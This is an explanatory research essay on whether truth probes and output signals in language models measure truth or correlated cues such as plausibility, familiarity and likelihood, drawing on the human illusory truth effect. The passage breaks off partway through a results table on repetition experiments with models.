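# Do Language Model Truth Signals Track Plausibility Rather Than Truth?

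## What is a truth signal in a language model, and what else might it measure?

A truth signal is any quantity inside a language model that researchers use to predict whether a statement or answer is true. Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and the fluent text they produce is sometimes false. In the early 2020s, researchers found that small classifiers could often sort true sentences from false ones using only the numbers a network computes while processing them. A reliable classifier could flag a wrong answer before anyone acted on it, or show that a model was asserting something that contradicted the information it carried.

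It is less clear what the classifiers detect. True sentences tend to be more plausible than false ones, their wording and subjects appear more often in a model's training text, and models usually assign them a higher probability. A classifier that detected any one of these properties would also label most sentences correctly.

### From text to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens. In "Paris is in France", for example, the vector for "France" comes to carry information about Paris as well. A token's vector at a particular layer is called a hidden state. The smallest Llama 2 model, which appears in much of this research, has 32 layers and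 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

After the last layer, the decoder head converts the hidden state at the final token into a probability for every token that might come next. After "The city of Paris is in", most of the probability should go to "France". Training adjusts the network's weights to give more probability to the token that came next in a human-written document. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes this as optimising for plausibility.

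That objective does not include truth, but encoding truth may still help a model meet it. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argues that after "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this an old misconception, while after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to the other planets. A network that predicts both continuations well must therefore represent the two sentences differently. This is a good argument for an internal difference, but that difference could just as well mark "writers treat this as a mistake" as "this is a mistake".

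Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested where in the network a truth signal might sit. They gave Llama 2 models a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and had the models label it TRUE or FALSE. Then they reran the prompt, each time replacing one hidden state with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Replacing the hidden states over the city's name moved the answer towards TRUE, as expected, and so did replacing those at the very end of the prompt, which already encode the answer. Replacing those over the statement's last word and full stop also had this effect, which suggests that the network gathers information about the whole statement there. Truth classifiers usually take their input from about that point.

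### How a probe learns from labels

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. To train one, a researcher collects statements with known labels, $y = 1$ for true and $y = 0$ for false, runs each through the language model and records one hidden state $h$ per statement. The language model itself stays as it was. The commonest probe is a logistic regression:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

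Here $w$ is a vector with as many entries as $h$, and $b$ is a single number. The product $w^\top h$ measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction $w$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1, the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe to $N$ statements means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make this loss small:

$$L(w, b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - y_i)\log\big(1 - p(h_i)\big)\Big]$$

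The loss is large when the probe gives a confident verdict against the label.

A mass-mean probe needs no such fitting. One averages the hidden states of the true statements to get $\mu^+$, averages those of the false statements to get $\mu^-$, and takes the difference:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s(h) = \theta^\top (h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the whole training set. A positive score counts as "true". Marks and Tegmark proposed this probe because logistic regression can tilt its direction to avoid interference from some other feature, and so miss the direction along which the network represents truth. (For test data of the same kind as the training data they also multiply by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives a better decision boundary.) Their remedy suits a feature that varies independently of truth. If the true statements in the training set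 are also the more plausible ones, the two averages differ in plausibility as well, and that difference goes straight into $\theta$.

The earliest truth probes differed somewhat from both recipes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched, without labels, for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one. Their method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small multi-layer network on labelled statements. On topics held back from training, its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) soon found, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that both methods fail to generalise in very basic ways.

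### Signals from the output, and how to score them

Some truth signals need no probe, because they come straight from the model's output probabilities. The likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every further token multiplies in another number below one, so long texts have tiny likelihoods whatever their content. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. For a text $u$ of $N$ tokens, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, write it as

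$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big\}$$

If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of one in ten, the likelihood of the sequence is 1 in 10,000 and the perplexity is 10, as though there were ten equally likely options at each step. With forty such tokens, the likelihood falls to $10^{-40}$ but the perplexity is still 10.

Another output signal, P(True), comes from asking the model whether an answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show a model a question, such as who was the first president of the United States, with a proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the "true" option, usually rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options sum to one. Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend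 to rate their own answers as more plausible, which makes it harder to separate right answers from wrong ones when the same model proposed them.

Researchers mostly compare such signals using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

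Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold that separates "true" from "false". Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on 245 sentences written by a language model, about half of them true. The probe labelled about 70% of the sentences true, and the version that used the last layer had an accuracy of 62% and an AUROC of 0.76. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.87 increased that version's accuracy to 71%. They wrote that the excess of "true" labels might be a hint that the probe classifies any plausible-sounding sentence as true, though they also suspected that the sentences were less clear-cut than those in the training set.

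### Properties that usually accompany truth

A statement is true if it fits the facts, so Marks and Tegmark use only plain factual statements. Even then, they do not try to separate true statements from uncontroversial or widely believed ones.

Plausibility is how well a statement fits what one would expect of the world. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example that "using a fork" is more plausible than "eating a fork", and notes that most research measures plausibility through human ratings. A statement's plausibility often doesn't match its truth. For example, a colleague who overslept might blame traffic for arriving late, which is a plausible but false explanation.

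Likelihood is a property of a sentence's wording. Azaria and Mitchell list the probabilities that one model, OPT-6.7b, assigns to some sentences. "The Earth is flat" gets about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, while "The world is round and rotates" gets about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, some eighteen thousand times less. Likelihood can also change when plausibility doesn't. Misspelling Kevin Durant's surname in "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" cuts the probability from roughly $3 \times 10^{-10}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$, though the claim is just as believable. Obvious truths can also get low probabilities because people rarely write them down. For example, "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" is less probable than "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", though both have six words.

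Familiarity is how often a statement, its wording or its subject has come up before, in training or in the current context. Many people have heard that we swallow eight spiders a year in our sleep. The claim is familiar but false, and on reflection it is not very plausible. Few people outside Morocco have heard of Tiztoutine, although it is a real town there.

Coherence, finally, is how well the parts of a statement fit with one another, the surrounding text and stored associations. A well-rehearsed alibi can be more coherent than an honest witness's account and still be false. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, notes that a single false statement may also be internally coherent. An outright contradiction cannot be true, however, so a probe sensitive to contradiction would detect some falsehoods without any knowledge of the world.

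Researchers do not always keep these properties apart, partly because the convenient measurements overlap. Perplexity, for example, stands for something close to familiarity in one study and for plausibility in another. Haller and colleagues use it to gauge how unlike the training data a statement is. In OLMo, a family of models with public training data, they found that perplexity correlates closely with how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) treat low perplexity as a sign of plausibility, but they caution that models often assign similar perplexities to sentences from inside and outside their training data.

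A probe could read any of these properties only if hidden states carry information about them, and there is good evidence that they do:

- **Likelihood.** In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a linear regression recovers a good part of a text's log-probability from the hidden states.
- **Plausibility.** *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that model representations reflect human judgements of how plausible an event is. Output probabilities follow them too: they broadly align with people's ratings of how likely events are, according to *Shades of Zero* (2025).
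- **Coherence.** Lee trained probes on a small Gemma 3 model to separate coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and similar puzzles. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.5 and the length of the text alone gave 0.54. With 85 statements built from 17 cases, this is the weakest of the findings.

Lee warns that "decodability is not identity", which applies to truth probes as much as to coherence probes. A direction in the hidden states can predict a label without representing what the label names. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief, even though they generalise well to other datasets.

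### When truth and plausibility disagree

Sorting statements by truth and plausibility gives four groups. "Paris is in France" is a plausible truth. "Cleopatra lived closer in time to the Moon landing than to the building of the Great Pyramid" is an implausible truth. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a plausible falsehood, and "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" is an implausible falsehood.

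The zebra example comes from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. For most topics, they made false statements by taking a true one and swapping in a value from a random other row of a table. Servedio and colleagues point out that this method pays little regard to plausibility and produces many trivially wrong sentences. In such data, falsehood and implausibility usually occur together, so there are few plausible false statements or implausible true ones.

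A made-up example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a probe gives each statement a score of $T + 2P$, where $T$ is $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and $P$ is $+1$ if it is plausible and $-1$ if it is implausible. Plausibility then counts twice as much as truth. The test set has 100 true statements, 90 of them plausible, and 100 false statements, 90 of them implausible. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is above zero.

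| Cell | Statements | Score $T + 2P$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible truth | 90 | +3 | "true", right |
| Implausible truth | 10 | −1 | "false", wrong |
| Plausible falsehood | 10 | +1 | "true", wrong |
| Implausible falsehood | 90 | −3 | "false", right |

The probe classifies 180 of 200 statements correctly, an accuracy of 90%. To compute the AUROC, we pair every true statement with every false one, which makes 10,000 pairs. The true statement scores higher in all but the 100 pairs that match an implausible truth (−1) with a plausible falsehood (+1), so the AUROC is 0.99. The probe misclassifies all 20 conflict cases, and its AUROC on those cases alone is 0, even though most people would take the overall AUROC as proof of a nearly perfect truth detector.

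This probe still contains information about truth. Among the plausible statements, the true ones score +3 and the false ones +1, so the probe ranks them perfectly, and it does the same for the implausible ones. A second probe whose score is $P$ alone also has an accuracy of 90% and fails on every conflict case, but its overall AUROC is 0.90, and it does no better than chance among equally plausible statements. Comparing equally plausible statements therefore distinguishes the two probes, which accuracy and the conflict cases cannot do.

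Why would a probe end up with such weights, when the labels it learned from were all correct? The mass-mean formula gives one route. Imagine that the hidden state holds truth along one direction and plausibility along another at right angles to it, with plausibility $a$ times as strong. In the example, $P$ averages +0.8 among the true statements and −0.8 among the false ones. The difference of the means then has length 2 along the truth direction and $1.6a$ along the plausibility direction, and the score works out as

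$$s = 2T + 1.6\,a^2 P$$

With $a \approx 1.6$, this is twice $T + 2P$, so the network only has to represent plausibility somewhat more strongly than truth. Logistic regression would avoid this problem when there is no noise, because truth alone separates the two classes perfectly. If the truth direction is noisy, however, logistic regression also does better by giving weight to plausibility, since a plausible statement in this set is nine times as likely to be true as false.

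The performance of the $T + 2P$ probe depends on how often truth and plausibility conflict. If a share $c$ of the true statements are implausible and the same share of the false ones are plausible, the probe's accuracy is $1 - c$ and its AUROC is $1 - c^2$. At $c = 0.5$, where plausibility does not predict truth, accuracy falls to 50% and AUROC to 0.75. At $c = 0$, both are perfect, and the data cannot show which of the two properties the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing.

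Probes lose much of their accuracy when the data change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Training on more than forty varied datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, which suggests there may be a general signal that probes can find. But varied training data only discourages a probe from relying on features peculiar to particular datasets. The probe could still rely on a property that accompanies truth in nearly all of them, as plausibility may well do. A high score therefore cannot show whether a probe measures truth, plausibility or a blend of the two unless the data include enough implausible truths and plausible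 falsehoods to score separately.

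## Why do people judge easy and repeated statements to be true, and what does that predict for models?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1970s. When people judge claims they cannot check, irrelevant things affect their judgments, such as whether they read the same claim two weeks earlier. The experiments show what errors people make when they rely on a cue that usually accompanies truth, and how knowledge and training change those errors. If a probe relies on a similar cue, it should make similar errors.

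### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, held three sessions, two weeks apart. At each session, college students read 60 claims and rated their confidence in the truth of each one. The claims were plausible and covered subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, but few students would have known the answers. One false statement, cited in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other forty were new each time. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while the average for the new statements did not change. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements. Psychologists call this effect of repetition the illusory truth effect.

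The effect has held up well. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some null results went unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at $g = 0.37$ (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where $g$ is the gap between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time. According to Ye and colleagues, an earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies by Dechêne and colleagues found an effect of 0.39 when it compared a statement's ratings before and after repetition, and 0.53 when it compared repeated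 statements with new ones.

True statements gained 0.46 and false ones 0.33 in the newer analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, participants encountered some statements up to 27 times. Their truth ratings rose with the number of encounters, with the largest gain at the second. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists successful replications with rumours, opinions, fake news, product claims and health information.

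Still, the repetition effect is small compared with people's ability to tell true from false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles and found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, that gap gives an AUROC of about 0.79. For headlines, Ye and colleagues estimate a repetition effect of only 0.17. If people had seen all the false headlines before and none of the true ones, the gap would shrink to 0.95 and the AUROC to 0.75. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different studies, but it suggests that a judge can depend on an irrelevant cue and still be right most of the time.

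### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement can make people remember it, find its content familiar or read it faster. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, changed only how easy the words were to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out clearly against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at about chance level and the easier ones significantly more often.

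Colour has nothing to do with geography, so this experiment is good evidence that ease alone can affect a truth judgement. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a third of the effect of repetition. Memory and familiarity could therefore also contribute substantially to the repetition effect.

Ease is sometimes relevant, however. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that a coherent, logically valid argument is easier to understand than an incoherent one, and may deserve a higher rating for that reason. But people respond to the ease more than to its source, so a clear typeface can have the same effect as a sound argument.

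### Claims that people know to be false

Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to accept that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots, even when they could correctly name the kilt if asked. Psychologists had at first assumed that the effect occurred only when people didn't know the facts. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reanalysed one of these experiments, in which 39 participants judged 176 statements. Half were true, half concerned facts that people were likely to know, and half had appeared in an earlier phase, with every combination equally common. One false statement about a little-known fact was that Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett.

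Fazio and colleagues concluded that people may rely on ease before they consult what they know. The alternative is that they consult their knowledge first and fall back on ease only when it fails. The difference between the two is easiest to see in a simplified model. Let $k$ be the chance that someone retrieves the relevant fact, $f$ the chance that the ease of a repeated statement leads them to call it true, and $g$ the chance that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. For a repeated falsehood, the chance of a "true" verdict is

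$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-k)\,[\,f + (1-f)\,g\,]$$

$$P_{\text{ease first}} = f + (1-f)(1-k)\,g$$

Suppose $f = 0.1$ and $g = 0.5$. Someone with no knowledge accepts a repeated falsehood 55% of the time, whether knowledge or ease comes first. Someone who retrieves the fact nine times in ten accepts a new falsehood 5% of the time. Repetition raises this to 5.5% if knowledge comes first and to 14.5% if ease comes first. Knowledge therefore prevents most errors in either order, and the dispute is over whether it also blocks most of the effect of repetition.

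*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared refined versions of these models. The models fitted older data about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 participants strongly favoured the one in which knowledge comes first. The meta-analysis is broadly consistent with this. When participants judged a statement's truth at their first encounter with it, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task instead. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth early may bring relevant knowledge to mind. A general warning that some statements were false made no detectable difference.

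### Claims that are absurd

People sometimes find a claim implausible because of what they know, but they also reject claims they have never considered. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that earlier exposure did not increase belief in statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square", though it did increase belief in statements that were only slightly plausible. Extreme implausibility seems to limit the effect of repetition, but this limit could also be an artefact of how researchers measure the effect.

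Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, made the case for an artefact with a simulation and a preregistered experiment. In their simulation, each statement has a plausibility $p$ on a hidden, unbounded scale. A person who judges it draws a value from a bell curve centred on $p$, with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$, and answers "true" if the value exceeds 0.5. Repetition adds a constant $m$ to the plausibility. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, write the resulting probabilities as

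$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{p - 0.5}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \theta^{\text{rep}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{p + m - 0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same $m$ raises acceptance most for statements that about half of people already accept. Aktepe and Heck estimated $m = 0.068$ from the experiment's data. With that value, acceptance of a statement rises from 50% to about 55%. A statement that 2.3% of people accept gains only 0.8 percentage points, and one that 97.7% accept gains 0.6.

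Fazio, Rand and Pennycook originally tested this idea by checking whether the observed effect peaked for statements that half of people accept, as a constant push predicts. Aktepe and Heck showed that, with only 80 statements, this test would often fail to rule out a push that is itself strongest for ambiguous statements. They therefore fitted four versions of the model to the individual judgements: a constant push, one that grows with plausibility, one that shrinks with it, and one that peaks in the middle. The data favoured the constant push over its nearest rival by a factor of 56, and a second dataset, from Nadarevic and colleagues, also supported it.

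The constant push can explain why repetition seemed to have no effect on belief in a square Earth. If 1% of people accept a claim when it is new, repetition with $m = 0.068$ raises this to about 1.4%. An experiment would need roughly 10,000 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, later found that repetition increases the perceived truth of highly implausible statements. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, consider whether low initial plausibility explains why repetition has a smaller effect on conspiracy claims.

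Aktepe and Heck stress that whether an effect counts as constant depends on the scale. In log-odds, the same effect is about 0.22 for the ambiguous statement and 0.32 for the very implausible one. This matters for probes because logistic regression works in log-odds. A cue can therefore change a probe's score most for some statements and its rate of "true" verdicts most for others.

### Familiarity, fluency and coherence

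The simplest explanation of the illusory truth effect is familiarity. Begg, Anas and Farinacci argued in 1992 that a statement seems true when its content seems familiar. A statement can still seem familiar after a person has forgotten where it came from, which leads to a distinctive kind of error.

Suppose people hear statements in men's and women's voices, and know that everything in a woman's voice is false. Let $r$ be the chance that a listener later remembers the voice, and $u$ the chance that familiarity leads the listener to judge a statement true when they don't remember the voice. Listeners then judge statements in a woman's voice true with probability $(1-r)u$, and those in a man's voice with probability $r + (1-r)u$. If $r = 0.2$ and $u = 0.7$, they accept 56% of the statements they originally knew to be false, which is more than they would accept by guessing. If $r = 0.6$, they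 accept only 28%. Repetition can therefore make people more or less likely to believe a discredited statement, depending on how well they remember its source.

In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, memory that a statement was false usually outweighed repetition. When a cue about the source marked statements as false, people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones, by 0.73 standard deviations, and feedback that a statement was false also reversed the usual effect of repetition. Plain "false" labels had no reliable effect. The comparison between kinds of cue is tentative because these figures rest on few results, only five for labels.

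According to the fluency account, reading a statement once makes it easier to process the second time. People notice the ease but not its cause, and take it as a sign that the statement is true. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) credit Reber and Schwarz with the first test of this idea. The colour experiment supports fluency over familiarity, because a clear typeface makes a statement easier to read even if the reader has never seen it before. Reaction times also fit this account. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) found that people read repeated questions faster and were biased towards answering "true". When the analysis included reading time, evidence for "true" also seemed to build up faster. So repetition probably affects both the evidence and the readiness to answer "true".

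Unkelbach and Rom proposed a third explanation in 2017, the referential theory. On this view, a statement's terms point to entries in memory, and the statement seems true if it has many such entries and the links among them fit together. Someone who has never heard of Osorno has no entry for it, so "Osorno is in Chile" has little to connect with. Reading the sentence creates an entry for Osorno and links it to Chile. When the sentence appears again, it seems true because it matches the link that the first reading created.

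The fluency account and the referential theory differ over what happens if the second sentence changes. After reading that Osorno is in Chile, a person should find "Osorno is in Peru" somewhat easier to read, because the name is no longer new, but the remembered link between Osorno and Chile contradicts it. Udry and Barber, as summarised by Ye and colleagues, argue that repetition increases perceived truth only if the meaning stays the same, so shared words and greater ease are not enough. Reworded statements with the same meaning do show the effect, which averaged 0.63 for them and 0.36 for exact repeats, a difference that was not significant. That result fits the referential theory, but also a version of the fluency account in which the ideas become easier to process along with the words.

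No single theory explains all the results. Making a statement easier to read creates no links in memory, so the referential theory has trouble explaining the colour experiment, while simple fluency has trouble explaining contradictory repeats. Ye and colleagues treat the theories as compatible, and they may well describe different parts of the same effect. Distinguishing them is still useful for studying probes, because each involves a different measurement. Familiarity can be measured by counting how often a statement or its subject occurs in the training text, and fluency by the statement's likelihood. Testing the referential theory would mean examining how well the statement fits what the model has stored.

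### Why ease is usually a good sign

Relying on ease to judge truth often works outside the laboratory, though it may look like a flaw in reasoning. Suppose a question has one right answer and nine wrong ones, and people give the right answer 80% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly. Each wrong answer then makes up about 2.2% of the answers one hears, and the right answer comes up 36 times as often as any particular wrong one. The answer that feels most familiar is therefore probably right.

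More generally, if a share $t$ of answers is correct and the mistakes spread evenly over $n$ wrong alternatives, the truth is the most common answer whenever

$$t > \frac{1-t}{n}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad t > \frac{1}{n+1}$$

If mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong answers, the correct answer is the most common one even when only 11% of answers are correct. But if all the mistakes fall on one wrong answer, the correct answer is the most common only when more than half of answers are correct. Ease should therefore mislead people most where many share a misconception, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A language model's training text should have the same pattern, with scattered errors that do little harm and fewer popular errors that look much like facts.

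Experiments remove this advantage by repeating as many false statements as true ones. Repetition then carries no information about truth, but participants keep using a rule that worked well for them elsewhere.

If people learn from experience that easy statements tend to be true, different experience should change their judgements. Unkelbach tested this in 2007 by making ease predict falsehood. Once participants had learned this, the illusory truth effect reversed, and they judged the easier statements less true. This is strong evidence that people learn what ease means from what has accompanied it before. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports a related result. As its title indicates, repetition can lead people to judge information fake as well as true, so it matters which question they are trying to answer.

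### Five predictions for a probe

The same reasoning gives testable predictions for a probe. The $T + 2P$ score from the earlier example is one case of

$$s = \tau T + \kappa C$$

where $C$ is the cue, whether that is plausibility, familiarity or likelihood, and a score above zero still means "true". A probe that responds to truth alone has $\kappa = 0$. If $\kappa$ is positive, five things should follow.

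1. Plausible falsehoods score high. When $C$ is the earlier $P$, a plausible falsehood scores $\kappa - \tau$, which is $2\kappa$ more than an implausible falsehood. If $\kappa$ is greater than $\tau$, the probe labels it true.

2. Implausible truths score low. They get $\tau - \kappa$, which is $2\kappa$ less than plausible truths, and if $\kappa$ is greater than $\tau$ the probe labels them false.

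3. Repetition lifts true and false statements alike. If repetition adds $r$ to the cue, the score rises by $\kappa r$ whatever the value of $T$. Verdicts should change mainly for statements that were close to the threshold. When all statements appear equally often, the AUROC should stay the same, and it should fall when only the false ones recur.

4. Knowledge reduces the error without removing it. A model that represents a fact more strongly has a larger $\tau$. With $\kappa = 1$, raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 2 takes a plausible falsehood from $+0.5$ to $-1$, so the verdict is now correct. But an implausible falsehood scores $-3$, and the gap of two points between them is as large as before.

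5. Training in which the cue predicts falsehood reverses or removes the error. If the true and false training statements are equally plausible on average, the mass-mean probe gives plausibility no weight. If 90% of the false ones are plausible and only 10% of the true ones are, the weight becomes negative, and the earlier $T + 2P$ probe turns into $T - 2P$.

The first two predictions are the easiest to test but the hardest to interpret. If a model lacks the fact that shows a plausible statement is false, even a perfect probe of its knowledge would label the statement true. The test can also be circular. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook define a statement's plausibility by how likely people are to judge it true, so for new statements, plausibility and judged truth are linked by definition. Testing a probe therefore requires evidence that the model has the relevant fact, and a measure of plausibility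 that does not come from the probe's own scores.

The third prediction avoids some of these problems because the statement stays the same and only the model's earlier exposure to it changes. But a higher score after repetition could be reasonable if the model treats repetition as testimony, since a person who hears a claim from two independent witnesses has more reason to believe it. An exact copy of a sentence the model has already read adds no such support, so a higher score after an exact copy is better evidence that the model is using a cue unrelated to truth.

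The fifth prediction can help show whether the error comes from the probe or the language model. If the probe has combined separate directions for truth and plausibility, training it on balanced data fixes the error. But the language model may have combined them itself, while learning from text in which true claims tend to be the familiar ones. Suppose that it represents only the mixture $T + 0.5C$, along a single direction. A probe trained on balanced data would find that direction, so its output would still mix truth and plausibility. Even the reversed data in the fifth prediction would not help. The gap between the true and false averages would shrink from 2 to 1.2, but the true average would still be higher, so the probe would point the same way. An error that survives balanced training therefore suggests that the mixture is in the model's representation.

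### Where the analogy is weak

The human experiments concern the effort people feel when a sentence is hard to read, for example because it is in pale yellow. The Llama 2 models pass every token through the same layers whether a sentence is easy or hard, so they have no obvious counterpart to processing speed. The nearest equivalent is probability, but a misspelt name makes a sentence less probable without requiring more layers, and the network need not treat low probability as difficulty. The human results therefore cannot establish that likelihood affects a model's truth signal; that requires experiments on the models themselves.

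People also judge ease by comparison. Dechêne and colleagues found an illusory truth effect only when easy and hard statements appeared together, but the few studies that gave repeated and new statements to separate groups are too imprecise to show whether mixing is necessary. A probe has fixed weights, so its score changes only when the hidden state changes. It usually scores each statement separately, so the other statements in the test set don't affect the result. A run of familiar items also can't make a probe more likely to label the next one true, as it might for a person.

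Language models may also make human-like errors because they pick up biases from the human writing they learn from. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found systematic biases in the answers of three models and used linear probes to tell prompts that encouraged a bias from prompts that discouraged it, with 97.8% accuracy. The paper did not test the illusory truth effect, but its results show that a model can be biased for reasons that involve no feeling of ease. If a probe's errors match the five predictions, that supports the claim that the probe depends on a cue, but it does not show that the cue works as fluency does in people.

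A model can encounter a repeated statement in its training data or in its prompt. Repetition in training changes the model's weights and can affect how it processes every later prompt, while repetition in a prompt changes only the hidden states computed from that text. For people, a recent reading and one from a month ago both work through memory, and the same experiments can cover both, but a model could show an effect of repetition in training without one from repetition in the prompt, or the reverse.

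The surrounding text also differs between training and prompts. A false claim that appears often in training may appear alongside corrections, as the claim that the sun orbits the Earth often does. The model then also learns that writers reject the claim, much as people learn from feedback that a repeated statement is false. A statement that is merely repeated in a prompt comes with no such correction. The simplest tests on models add copies of a statement to the prompt, and experiments of this kind cannot show the effect of thousands of occurrences in the training text.

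## Does repetition make language models treat a statement as truer?

If a truth signal depends partly on familiarity, repeating a statement should raise its score whether or not the statement is true. Researchers have looked for this effect by repeating statements in a prompt and by training models on many texts that contain the same false claim. Many of these experiments record only the model's answers. A model can become more likely to answer "true" while the hidden states that a probe reads stay much the same, so a change in answers is only indirect evidence that a probe's scores would change.

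### Truth ratings after repetition in a prompt

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the first test of the illusory truth effect on a language model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003. They wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and simulated 1,000 participants. Each simulated participant rated 32 statements from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (very sad to very cheerful). GPT-3 has no memory between prompts, so the researchers listed these statements and their ratings in a second prompt, then had the model rate 32 statements, half of them from the list. A thousand people did the same task online.

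Let $r$ be a statement's average rating when new and $r'$ its average after exposure. Griffin and colleagues fitted

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

The offset is the gain for a statement rated at the midpoint of the scale, and the tilt is the change in that gain for each extra point of initial rating. When the first rating was on a different scale, the truth offset was 0.54 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for people. GPT-3's tilt was −0.18, so a statement first rated 2 would rise to 2.81, while one first rated 5 would rise only to 5.27. Some of this tilt may be noise, because a statement whose first average was high partly by luck will tend to be rated lower the second time.

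None of the other three scales had a significant offset, so exposure did not simply lead GPT-3 to give higher numbers. The truth offset also disappeared when the first rating was itself about truth. People show the same pattern, but GPT-3 may have copied its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, used the same statements to test four newer models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One post appeared in all five feeds and the other fifteen appeared once each. The model could comment on a post, reshare it or ignore it. Then, with the feeds still in its context, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

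| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
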